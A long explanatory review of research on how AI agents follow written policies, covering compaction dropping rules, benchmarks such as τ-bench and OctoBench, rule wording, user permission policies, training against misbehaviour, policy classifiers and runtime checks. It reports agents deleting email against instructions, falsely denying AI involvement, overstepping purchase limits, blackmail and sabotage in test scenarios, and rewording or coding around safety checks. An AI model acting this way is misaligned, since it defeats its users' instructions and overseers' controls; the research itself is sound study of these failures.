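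Compaction can remove instruction files from an agent's context, though some harnesses restore part of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads the CLAUDE.md file in a project's main folder after each compaction, but a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder stays out of the context until the agent next reads a file in that subfolder. OpenClaw can re-insert sections of AGENTS.md, but only if the user turns this on.

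A sentence typed into the chat, like Yue's, has no such protection unless it is recent enough to be kept word for word or the harness keeps the first message. The office agent's email rule would survive because it is in the system message, but if Priya had typed "Show me every email before you send it" into the chat that morning, her instruction could be lost.

### Putting the rule back

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores rules outside the part of the context that the harness summarizes and inserts them word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. It didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of 84 permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full, uncompacted history.

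The method requires someone to identify the rules first, and Chen notes that it can't protect a rule nobody has stated in quotable form. Attackers can also plant text that makes a summarizer drop a rule or persuades an agent that a re-inserted rule no longer applies.

Wang and colleagues automated the first step. A small model read each user message and added any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attached after the summary. The list captured more than 90% of the rules. When the researchers had the agent choose between a permitted and a forbidden response, it chose the permitted one 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it. Guessing would give about 50%. As they describe it, the list only grows, so if Yue had later approved the deletions, the old instruction to wait might still have been on it.

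Restating the rule worked less well in the recreated inbox. When the user repeated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. One likely reason is that a summary can change the task as well as omit the rule. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam email, so the restated rule contradicted the agent's description of its task.

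Min and Chen found that such additions are common. They examined 26,881 entries in summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt and tried to trace each one to a tool result or an earlier summary. An automated check found no source for 68% of the entries listing work still to do, though the check tended to be too strict. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the whole list, and the agent sent titles the friend hadn't asked for.

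Of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen could analyse, 29 failed on an action that carried out a specific summary entry, and in 15 of those the entry had changed the task's meaning. Deleting entries that had no source raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Their filter accepts only tool results and earlier summaries as sources. This suits tasks where the user makes a single request and the harness keeps it word for word. In a long conversation, the filter would also have to accept the user's messages as sources, or it could delete an instruction like Yue's that the summary had kept.

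## How well agents follow policy written into their context

An agent can have a rule in its context at every call and still break it. To follow the email rule, the office agent has to notice that the rule applies to what it is about to do, work out what the rule means in this case, choose an action that complies, and do all this again at every later step. It can fail at any of these stages.

| Stage | How the office agent could fail |
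|---|---|
| Noticing | It replies to everyone on a long thread without checking that one recipient is an outsider |
| Interpreting | It decides that a lawyer on the company's payroll of advisers is not "outside the company" |
| Choosing | It reasons correctly that the rule forbids the email, then sends it because Priya has a deadline |
| Repeating | It checks the recipients of nine emails but not of the tenth |

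Each failure needs a different remedy. Defining "outside the company" would help an agent that misread the rule, but not one that understood the rule and broke it. Most tests record only whether the agent complied, so researchers have to infer the stage at which it failed from what changes its behaviour.

### Customer-service tests

The best-known tests of policy following are the τ-bench family from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Each test covers one line of business, such as an airline or a shop. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes each test as having a policy document, a database, tools that read or change it, and a set of tasks. A second language model plays the customer, using a description of what that customer wants.

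Suppose a customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The agent should look up the booking, decline the change and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks in τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench, require a refusal and others require a change to the database, and the agent must also satisfy written checks on the conversation.

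Checking the database catches wrong outcomes more easily than violations of procedure. If the policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, an agent that makes the right change without asking still leaves the database correct. So does an agent that does nothing in a task that calls for a refusal.

τ-bench also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k independent trials, averaged over the tasks:

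```
pass^k = average over tasks i of (p_i)^k
```

Here p_i is the chance of solving task i in one trial. If p_i is 0.8 for every task, pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 17%. But if the agent always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others 60% of the time, its single-trial average is still 80%, while pass^8 is 51%. In the second case, an operator could send the difficult kinds of request to a person.

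When τ-bench came out in 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and failed others repeatedly.

Models have since surpassed those scores. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. The top score in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* on 22 October 2026 was 80.2%, by Claude Fable 5. Errors in the test may account for part of the airline failures. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because some of the answer keys contradicted the policy. In March 2026 Barres and other developers released τ³-bench, in which Sierra included many corrections to the older tasks.

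Scores are much lower when the agent has to find the policy itself. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds a banking test whose rules are spread over about 700 documents, including internal procedures for disputes and replacement cards. According to Sierra, a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. In an Artificial Analysis ranking from around September 2026, the best model, Qwen3.8 Max, scored 51.3%, and the next two were within a point of it.

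Results for a single model, Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1, show the same contrast. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* quotes the company's figures as 94.7% on telecom, 76.7% on airline, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on banking. But the banking tasks differ from the others in ways besides the need to search, and Shi and colleagues report that agents also reason poorly about complicated policies. The documents total about 195,000 tokens, so an operator could fit them all into a million-token context window. The agent would then not need to search, but it would still have to work out which rules apply.

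### Rules that nobody mentions

Agents rarely look for a policy if the task doesn't mention one. Many open-source projects now have rules about AI-written contributions, often in a contributing guide or in the template for a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code). *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 real issues from 49 projects with such rules. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had to write a fix and a pull request description for each issue.

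In 347 runs, the rule was outside the instruction file that the harness loads automatically. The agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of those runs (3.5%). Of the 248 violations, 242 came in runs where the agent never opened that file.

The researchers then removed the agents' need to search for the rule. In one condition, they quoted the rule in the instruction file. In another, after the agent finished, they told it which rule it had broken and asked it to correct its work. The table gives the range of compliance across the four agents. The last column covers only runs in which the agent had broken the rule.

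| What the rule requires | Unaided | Rule quoted at the start | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to contribute, because the project bans AI work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run certain checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

Agents often failed to disclose AI involvement because they had not noticed the rule requiring it. Quoting the rule raised Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rate from 37% to 77% and GPT-5.5's from 40% to 76%. Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had taken part. Quoting the rule hardly affected whether agents ran the required checks, but they nearly always ran them after a correction. GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 1 of 25 runs unaided and in all 27 runs in which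 it received a correction.

Bans had little effect even when the agent had their exact text. GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs when the ban was in its instruction file. After a correction, Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 runs, while GPT-5.5 withdrew nothing in 30. The claim in the paper's abstract that agents never refused under any condition is therefore slightly too strong.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist those that undo it. This fits the results for corrections but not those for quoted bans. Agents with the ban in their instruction files had it before writing any code, so they had nothing to undo, yet three of the four still never declined. Yang and colleagues also suggest that training may reward agents for finishing tasks and almost never for declining them, which would fit both results.

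The scoring was also strict, because an agent passed only if it declined and gave the project's ban as its reason. An agent that wrote the fix but warned the user not to submit it would have failed, even though nothing left the test environment and the user could have used the fix privately. The figures for leaving a step to a human come from only 9 or 10 runs per agent, and a result of 0 out of 9 is compatible with a true rate as high as 34%.

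### How the rule is worded

Most operators put their rules where the agent will receive them, but they still have to decide how to word them. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four phrasings of one rule, McMillan's "@tracked" comment rule, in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* They added the rule as the last line of the instruction file in 86 programming tasks and ran each version three times with four pairs of model and harness.

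The table gives the share of sessions in which every function had the comment. The wordings are shortened.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment to every function you add or modify" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| With a reason: the same, "because our code-audit system uses this marker" | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
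| Conditional: "If you add or modify a function, add the comment" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibitive: "Never add or modify a function without the comment" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional wording did worse than both the direct wording and the wording with a reason in all three pairs where style made a reliable difference. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never complied, so its results are weak evidence about style. Giving a reason made no difference to compliance in Opus 5, lowered it in Sonnet 5 and raised it in gpt-oss-120b, so wording tuned on one model may not suit another. The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the two open-weight models ran in a different harness, qwen-code, so the open-weight models' low scores may come from the model, the harness or the combination.

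Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it must first judge whether the condition holds. But the direct wording contains the same condition, since it also covers only functions that the agent adds or modifies. The form of the sentence seems to matter even when its meaning stays the same.

The study used only one text for each style, so the differences may come from the particular sentences, especially in the prohibitive version, which is a double negative that requires an action. Sonnet 5's 17.3% therefore can't be used to predict how often it would follow a plain prohibition such as "Do not send email to any address outside the company." The rule about comments is also arbitrary, and breaking it has no visible consequence for the task.

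A single omission fails the whole session, which lowers all the rates. An agent with an independent 90% chance of including the comment in each of five functions would pass only 59% of sessions. McMillan's rates of about 64% are per function, so they aren't comparable with these per-session rates.

The kind of task can affect compliance as much as the wording of the instruction. In McMillan's experiment, Sonnet 4.6 added the required comment to 71% of functions when it built a new dashboard and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Rearranging the instruction files never produced a gap that large. The agent may be less likely to notice that the rule applies when it edits an existing function, but only one task consisted mainly of such edits.

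### Keeping many rules at once

A real policy has many rules, and an agent that usually keeps each one may seldom keep them all. If it keeps each of ten rules 85% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that it keeps all ten is:

```
0.85^10 ≈ 0.20
```

To keep all ten in 90% of tasks, it would have to keep each one about 99% of the time.

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 217 tasks that combine instructions from system messages, users, project files, tool definitions and saved notes. Each task has an average of 33 yes-or-no checks. On average, the eight models tested, all from late 2025, passed between 79.8% and 85.6% of the checks in a task, but they passed every check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks.

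The drop is severe, but much smaller than it would be if failures were independent. In that case, an agent that passed each check 85.6% of the time would pass all 33 in fewer than 1% of tasks, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 28.1%. Failures must therefore cluster, with many in some tasks and none in others. The 20% figure for ten rules is also only a rough guide for this reason. An operator needs to measure how often the agent follows the whole policy, as well as how often it follows each rule.

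Models followed instructions from saved notes much better than instructions from skill files, where Opus 4.5 passed every check in 58.5% of cases and MiniMax-M2.1 in 12.3%. Most models also did worse in longer interactions, but Opus 4.5 did not.

Ding and colleagues also took runs with partial failures, told four models which checks they had failed and let them try again. The share of tasks with no failures rose from 21.4% to 38.2% for ChatGLM-4.6 and from 38.4% to 45.6% for Opus 4.5. Even after being told its mistakes, each model still broke some rule in more than half of these tasks. Language models wrote the checklists and judged the runs, but three different judges ranked the models almost identically.

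### Rules that users write for themselves

An agent can follow a policy perfectly and still do things its user wouldn't want, if the user wrote a poor policy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent in a trial with 113 people from outside the software industry. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying an airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned tasks.

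One group of participants approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Software applied these rules in the simulation, so no agent could misread or ignore them.

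| | Approved each action | Model screened actions | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an out-of-scope action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of out-of-scope actions than people asked to approve each action, by 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The difference between rule writers and the group with model screening was less certain. Rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead in their group, they had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15, so permissive rules were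 not the main reason for the lower blocking rate.

It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. Those who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it, so the people still answering may have been more permissive. But this can't explain the lower blocking rate, which also counts the actions that "never" rules stopped. Writing rules may make people feel protected and so less careful, though the trial didn't test that. Yan also recruited some participants only for the rule-writing group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

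People sometimes wanted the agent to take actions that counted as out of scope. The system asked 31 rule-writers about calling the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them approved, as did more than 80% of those asked in the other groups. The 20-point gap therefore measures how well people confined the agent to its task, and only partly how well they protected their own interests.

People may choose "ask" because the right answer depends on details that a short rule can't cover. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) studied this for shopping agents in *Preference Is Not Permission*. They asked 15 people to play a given customer and decide, case by case, whether the agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. The cases varied one factor at a time, such as whether reviews settled the customer's main concern, whether the item was returnable and how its price compared with the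 customer's limit.

The 16 models tested often went further than people allowed, and some bought products even when their own output recorded that the evidence was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped buying automatically in all cases when only the seller was changed, from an established one to one with no ratings. The least cautious models still bought in 93% to 100% of cases.

People also disagreed with one another, but each person was fairly predictable. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's decisions predicted that person's other decisions with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. It did better than any of 80 combinations of AI model and standing instruction, even when the researchers picked the best combination for each person. The five instructions, which were the same for everyone, ranged from buying only when certain to just buying the best match.

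The experiment shows that a general instruction about caution fits individuals badly, but not whether a detailed rule in the person's own words would do better. The participants were playing a role, with no money of their own at stake. A predictor trained on clothing purchases did not carry over to hotel bookings.

### A written specification for a team of agents

When several agents share a job, each may follow its own instructions while nobody checks that the whole result meets the policy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written safety specification helps. In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

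No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27. Each treated patient cost $4,000 and each of the others cost $500, so the average cost per patient would be at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and the researchers compared a single agent's choices with those of a team of a manager and eight programmers.

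Teams of agents usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models.

In one version, the manager first wrote a specification of what the whole system had to do to be safe and shared it with every programmer. In another, the manager made one programmer responsible for the finished system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. The table shows the average gain over the ordinary team across all five models. The last column shows the share of that gain that three behaviours could statistically explain: testing the whole program, discovering harm and trying to fix it.

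| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught | Share linked to testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 points | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points | 84% |

The specification helped somewhat, though how much varied by model, and it didn't lead agents to test the finished program more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each programmer more cautious about their own part. A lead, by contrast, was responsible for noticing when the parts failed together. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't assign the three behaviours, so the percentages aren't proof that testing and fixing caused the gains.

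Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. When a rule is addressed to everyone, each agent may assume that another will act on it, which the researchers call diffusion of responsibility.

Teams with both a specification and a lead also did best at building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, though with Opus 4.6 the team still scored 8 points below a single agent. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest here, at 3 points. Even among Claude models, the only ones tested, a team's result on one task poorly predicted its result on the other.

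## Whether to put a rule in context, in training or in software

A company that wants to stop its agent from emailing outsiders can put the rule in the system message. Alternatively, the model's developer could train the model to refuse such requests without that instruction, or the company could program the email tool to reject outside addresses. In the notation used earlier, text changes the context c_t and training changes the weights θ. A software check changes neither, but it can block the action the model has chosen.

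| | Text in context | Behaviour trained into the weights | Software check on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | Anyone who can edit the system message | The model's developer, or a company that retrains an open-weight model | Whoever runs the harness or the email server |
| How fast | Minutes | Usually weeks | Minutes for a setting, days for new code |
| What it costs | Ten tokens in every call | Training data, computing time and fresh tests | Programming and upkeep, but almost nothing per email |
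| Who can read it | Anyone with access to the system message | Nobody; people can only test how the model behaves | Anyone with access to the code or settings |
| How it fails | The agent overlooks, misreads or overrides it, or a summary drops it | The model behaves differently in situations unlike its training | It blocks permitted emails, or the agent takes a route it doesn't cover |

Training is the worst place for the email rule, because one model serves thousands of companies and only some of them forbid outside email. Training works better for norms that hold nearly everywhere, such as protecting customers' social security numbers. Agents mostly followed that norm even after a summary had left out the written rule.

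### Training a model on a written specification

A developer can use text in context to produce the training data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method with four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant part of its safety specification in the system message, gives the model a request, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model that has the specification filters out poor examples.
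3. It deletes the specification from the records and trains the model on what remains, so the model learns to reason about rules that are no longer in its context.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores new answers against the specification.

The third step looks for new weights θ′ that make the model reason (z) and answer (a) much as the old weights did with the specification present:

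```
π_θ′(z, a | c) ≈ π_θ(z, a | specification, c)
```

Earlier training methods used written rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's o1 was the company's first model trained on the rules themselves. In one sample, a user encoded a request for untraceable payments in a simple cipher. The model decoded the request, recalled the relevant policy in its reasoning and refused.

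A specification trained into the weights takes up no room in the context window, and compaction can't remove it. But the developer has to retrain the model after every revision, and the model works from memory, so it may recall a rule incorrectly or in an outdated version.

### Training on reasons at Anthropic

Whether a trained rule holds in a new situation depends heavily on the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three fictional scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour.

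| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Claude resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those replies | 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advising users on the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The researchers got the better replies by adding instructions to the system message, such as to be "deeply opposed to deception", and removed these instructions before training. OpenAI's method is similar. For the advice data, Claude also rewrote each reply with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in its context. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, so the advice examples did little by themselves.

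Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools. In their view, when the model acted as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The researchers therefore also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fiction about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. In further experiments, such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

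Narrower training produced misleadingly good test scores. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented temptations similar to those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to almost zero. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

Other evidence on how well such training generalizes is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI's model and documents differed from Anthropic's, so both results can be right. Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The team found that efforts to shape Claude's character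 often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A developer who relies on training for a rule therefore has to test the rule in settings unlike the training data. A 1% rate in fictional blackmail tests, for example, is weak evidence of whether an agent will follow a company's limits on email.

### Classifiers that read a policy

A company can also put its rule in the context of a second model, which only judges what the first one proposes. OpenAI released two open-weight models for this purpose in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about them and returns a label. A conventional classifier learns one fixed policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new labels and more training. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the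 Fly* says a policy change takes hours with the new models, compared with weeks for a conventional classifier.

This flexibility sacrifices some accuracy and requires a lot of computing. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got every label right in 46.3% of cases when applying several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5. Both scores are low partly because errors add up across policies. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better than a model reasoning from the policy, and recommends considering one for complex risks.

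*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reports an average of 13.3 seconds per item for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 0.11 seconds for Llama Guard 3 8B, which has a fixed list of harms. The ratio of about 120 depends on the set-up, since the OpenAI model had a median time of 0.67 seconds in another study. OpenAI limits how often it runs its internal version of the model by using small classifiers to choose what to assess, and sometimes lets the model finish after the user has received a reply. A late verdict is useful for a post that a website can take down, but not for an email that has already been sent.

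The other study, *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026), shows that a new policy can take little work to write. It used 106 lines of plain text on passwords, personal data and confidential business information to screen what developers type into coding agents. After about 15 minutes of edits to the first draft, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 96.5% of the sensitive prompts in a synthetic test set and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. With a one-line instruction, the same model caught 60.1%. The choice of model also mattered, since Llama 3.1 8B caught only 64.1% with the full policy.

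Park and colleagues also report that rewriting the policy as JSON lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 90.7%. However, the rates of missed and wrongly blocked prompts they report for the JSON version imply an accuracy of about 96%. Much of the gap may come from how they counted "review" verdicts, so the reported drop is weak evidence that prose works better.

A classifier can score well without relying much on the policy it receives, if the policy forbids what most policies forbid. *LPG* (2026) tested for this by taking content that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy and checking whether the verdict changed to "safe". The verdict changed 64% of the time with Qwen3-4B and 82% when that model reasoned first, but only 36% with DynaGuard-8B, a model built for reading policies. If a company lifted its email ban, such a classifier might keep enforcing it.

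In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found similar trouble in a small classifier that returns labels without written reasoning, in about 58 milliseconds per case. They edited rules, then tested 30 cases whose right answer had changed and 30 whose answer had not. One of the classifier's two outputs was right on all the unchanged cases but on only 21 of the changed ones. When they cut a data retention limit from 90 days to 30, this output still approved all six cases that now broke the rule. The other output was right on every changed case but wrongly flagged six of the unchanged ones. An operator who edits a policy therefore needs to retest both kinds of case.

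### Checks that depend on earlier steps

Ordinary software can enforce some rules without a model's judgment. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that text in context only shifts the probability of an action, while a check between the agent and its tools can stop it. Suppose putting the email rule in context reduces the chance of a forbidden email to 1% per request. Over 200 independent requests, the chance of at least one such email is still 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A check in the email tool reduces that chance to zero for emails sent through that tool.

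The paper, which is conceptual and reports no experiments, defines a check as a function. It calls the function π, written here as g to avoid confusion with the decision function:

```
g_j(k, H_i, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
```

Here k is the agent's identity and registered details, and H_i is its path so far, a list of i completed steps with their inputs and outputs. s* is the proposed next step. The shared state Σ holds facts about all the company's agents that may not appear in any one agent's path. The function returns the probability that step s* would break rule j. The same inputs must always give the same result, so an auditor can rerun the function and confirm why it stopped an action.

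Access control, such as removing an agent's email tool, uses only k and the type of step, so it can't express a rule that depends on what the agent did earlier. Suppose the company replaces its ban with a rule that once an agent has opened a confidential file, it may email an outsider only after a person has approved that email. The function returns 1 for an outside email if the path contains a confidential file and no approval for that email, and 0 otherwise.

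| Proposed step | Relevant part of the path | g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a brochure to Reyes | No confidential file | 0 | The tool sends it |
| Open the Halden contract | No confidential file | 0 | The file opens |
| Email the contract to Reyes | Confidential file, no approval | 1 | The harness stops it and asks the head of legal |
| Email the contract to Reyes again | Confidential file, approval for this email | 0 | The tool sends it |
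| Email a brochure to a client | Confidential file, no approval for this email | 1 | The harness stops it |

The harness treats the two brochure emails differently because the agent opened the contract in between. It doesn't need to search the whole path each time if it records whether the agent has opened a confidential file and keeps a list of approvals. If the agent saved the contract's terms in a note and a colleague's agent emailed the note, neither agent's path alone would show the problem, so Σ would have to record that the note came from a confidential file.

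The last row is probably a false alarm, since a brochure is harmless. Kaptein and colleagues give an approval rule that accepts any earlier approval in the path, so it would have let the brochure through. It would also let the agent email a second confidential contract after a person had approved only the first. Whoever writes the function has to choose between these errors.

Some checks return values between 0 and 1, such as one that scores an outside email by the most sensitive file the agent has opened. The paper combines the scores of several rules into the probability that the step breaks at least one:

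```
v = 1 − (1 − g_1) × (1 − g_2) × ...
```

Scores of 0.5 and 0.2 give a combined score of 0.6. This calculation assumes the rules are independent, although one sensitive file could raise several scores at once. The company then decides how much risk to accept, because a system that avoids breaking rules by blocking every action can't do any work.

Even a strict check works only if every action passes through it. An agent that can run code might bypass the check by writing its own program to send email. The confidential-file rule also depends on someone having labelled the files correctly.

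### Rules that need judgment

Many instructions can't be written as a function like this. Software can compare an address with a list, but it can't easily decide whether an email summarizes a contract fairly or whether a reply to an upset client is tactful. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue that rules belong in the agent's own reasoning. Before each consequential action, their agent consults a layered set of rules, then proceeds, corrects its plan or refers the decision to a person. They cite research finding that people follow internalized rules more reliably than rules enforced by others.

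The comparison with people is weak in the most important respects, as Bandara and colleagues largely concede. A model reads the rules afresh each time, can reach different verdicts on different runs, and can be manipulated. Their proposal therefore still puts the rules in context as text, but requires the agent to stop and reason about them. This can handle vague rules that a fixed check can't, but the agent can still get them wrong.

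*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how many written rules a check could cover. It divides the instruction files of 64 popular software projects into 2,116 statements and classes 1,361 of them (64%) as policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on an agent's action, and the rest as descriptions. The table sorts the policies by what a check would have to observe.

| What a check must observe | Share of policies | Example |
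|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style of communication | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| A single action | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several actions and their order or data | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

So 83% of the policies concern something that software could observe. But 74% of those also depend on information that isn't in the rule, usually about the project and sometimes about the current task. "Run the full test suite" doesn't specify the command, and enforcing a ban on updating dependencies "without approval" requires information about whether the user has approved. Checking the office agent's email rule similarly requires a list of the company's addresses.

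By these figures, only about 22% of the policies could become fixed checks directly from their wording. The share falls to roughly 6% without those about file contents, which *ActPlane*'s system doesn't enforce. The survey covers coding projects, and language models did most of the labelling, with people reviewing a sample of 100 statements. The proportions may differ for company policies, but somebody or something usually has to interpret a written rule before software can enforce it.

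### Turning written rules into checks

Zheng and colleagues give that job to the agent, which has read the project and knows its test command. The agent writes a short formal rule, such as one that blocks a commit unless the tests have passed. The operating system enforces the rule even when a script makes the commit, which a check on tool calls would miss. The agent can't weaken rules that were in force before it started. Rules it writes for itself offer less protection, because a hijacked agent could leave them out.

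On 361 personal-assistant tasks, using rules a model had written in advance, the system prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it and slowed agents by about 2%. It can still miss an action in an unfamiliar form, since a rule that matches the usual Git command won't catch a different program that does the same thing.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use a separate model to write a policy for each task. This model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a hidden instruction in an email can't influence it. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy makes the agent read the transactions first, then lets it send money only to a sender listed there and only in a listed amount. The researchers worked out that, even if an agent were completely hijacked, the policies would rule out 93% to 95% of attacks on one benchmark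 and 62% to 85% on another with longer tasks. Agents completed almost as many tasks with the policies as without them.

*Sapien* takes the user's request as the standard of what is allowed, and a vague request produces a loose policy. For Priya's request, a good policy would permit one email to Reyes with the contract attached. It would stop an attacker from redirecting the contract, but it would also allow exactly the email that the company forbids. The company's rule needs a check of its own, and each way of writing one loses something:

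| Translation of "Do not send email to any address outside the company" | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Block every address that doesn't end in the company's domain | It stops emails to exempt law firms and allows them to a temporary contractor with a company address |
| Do the same, but allow the exempt firms' domains | It lets any file go to anyone at those firms, and the list can go out of date |
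| Ask a person about every outside address | The person may approve requests without reading them |
| Ask a model whether the email respects the purpose of the rule | The model may misjudge it, or text in the email may mislead it |

None of these checks covers a file-sharing link, which may defeat the rule's purpose without breaking its wording. *Sapien* uses the last approach for conditions that code can't test, but limits the model to one yes-or-no question about specific values. The model is less likely to get that wrong than a question about whether an action is acceptable overall.

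IBM's agent CUGA puts some rules in context and enforces others in software. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) describe its five kinds of policy in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*. Some add instructions to the system message or the tool descriptions. Others run outside the model's reasoning, including one that blocks forbidden requests before they reach the agent and one that holds risky tool calls until a person approves them. In their demonstration, the first check blocks a request to delete every customer contact. They then suppose that an attacker gets past this check by rewording the request, and the approval step stops the agent from deleting a database.

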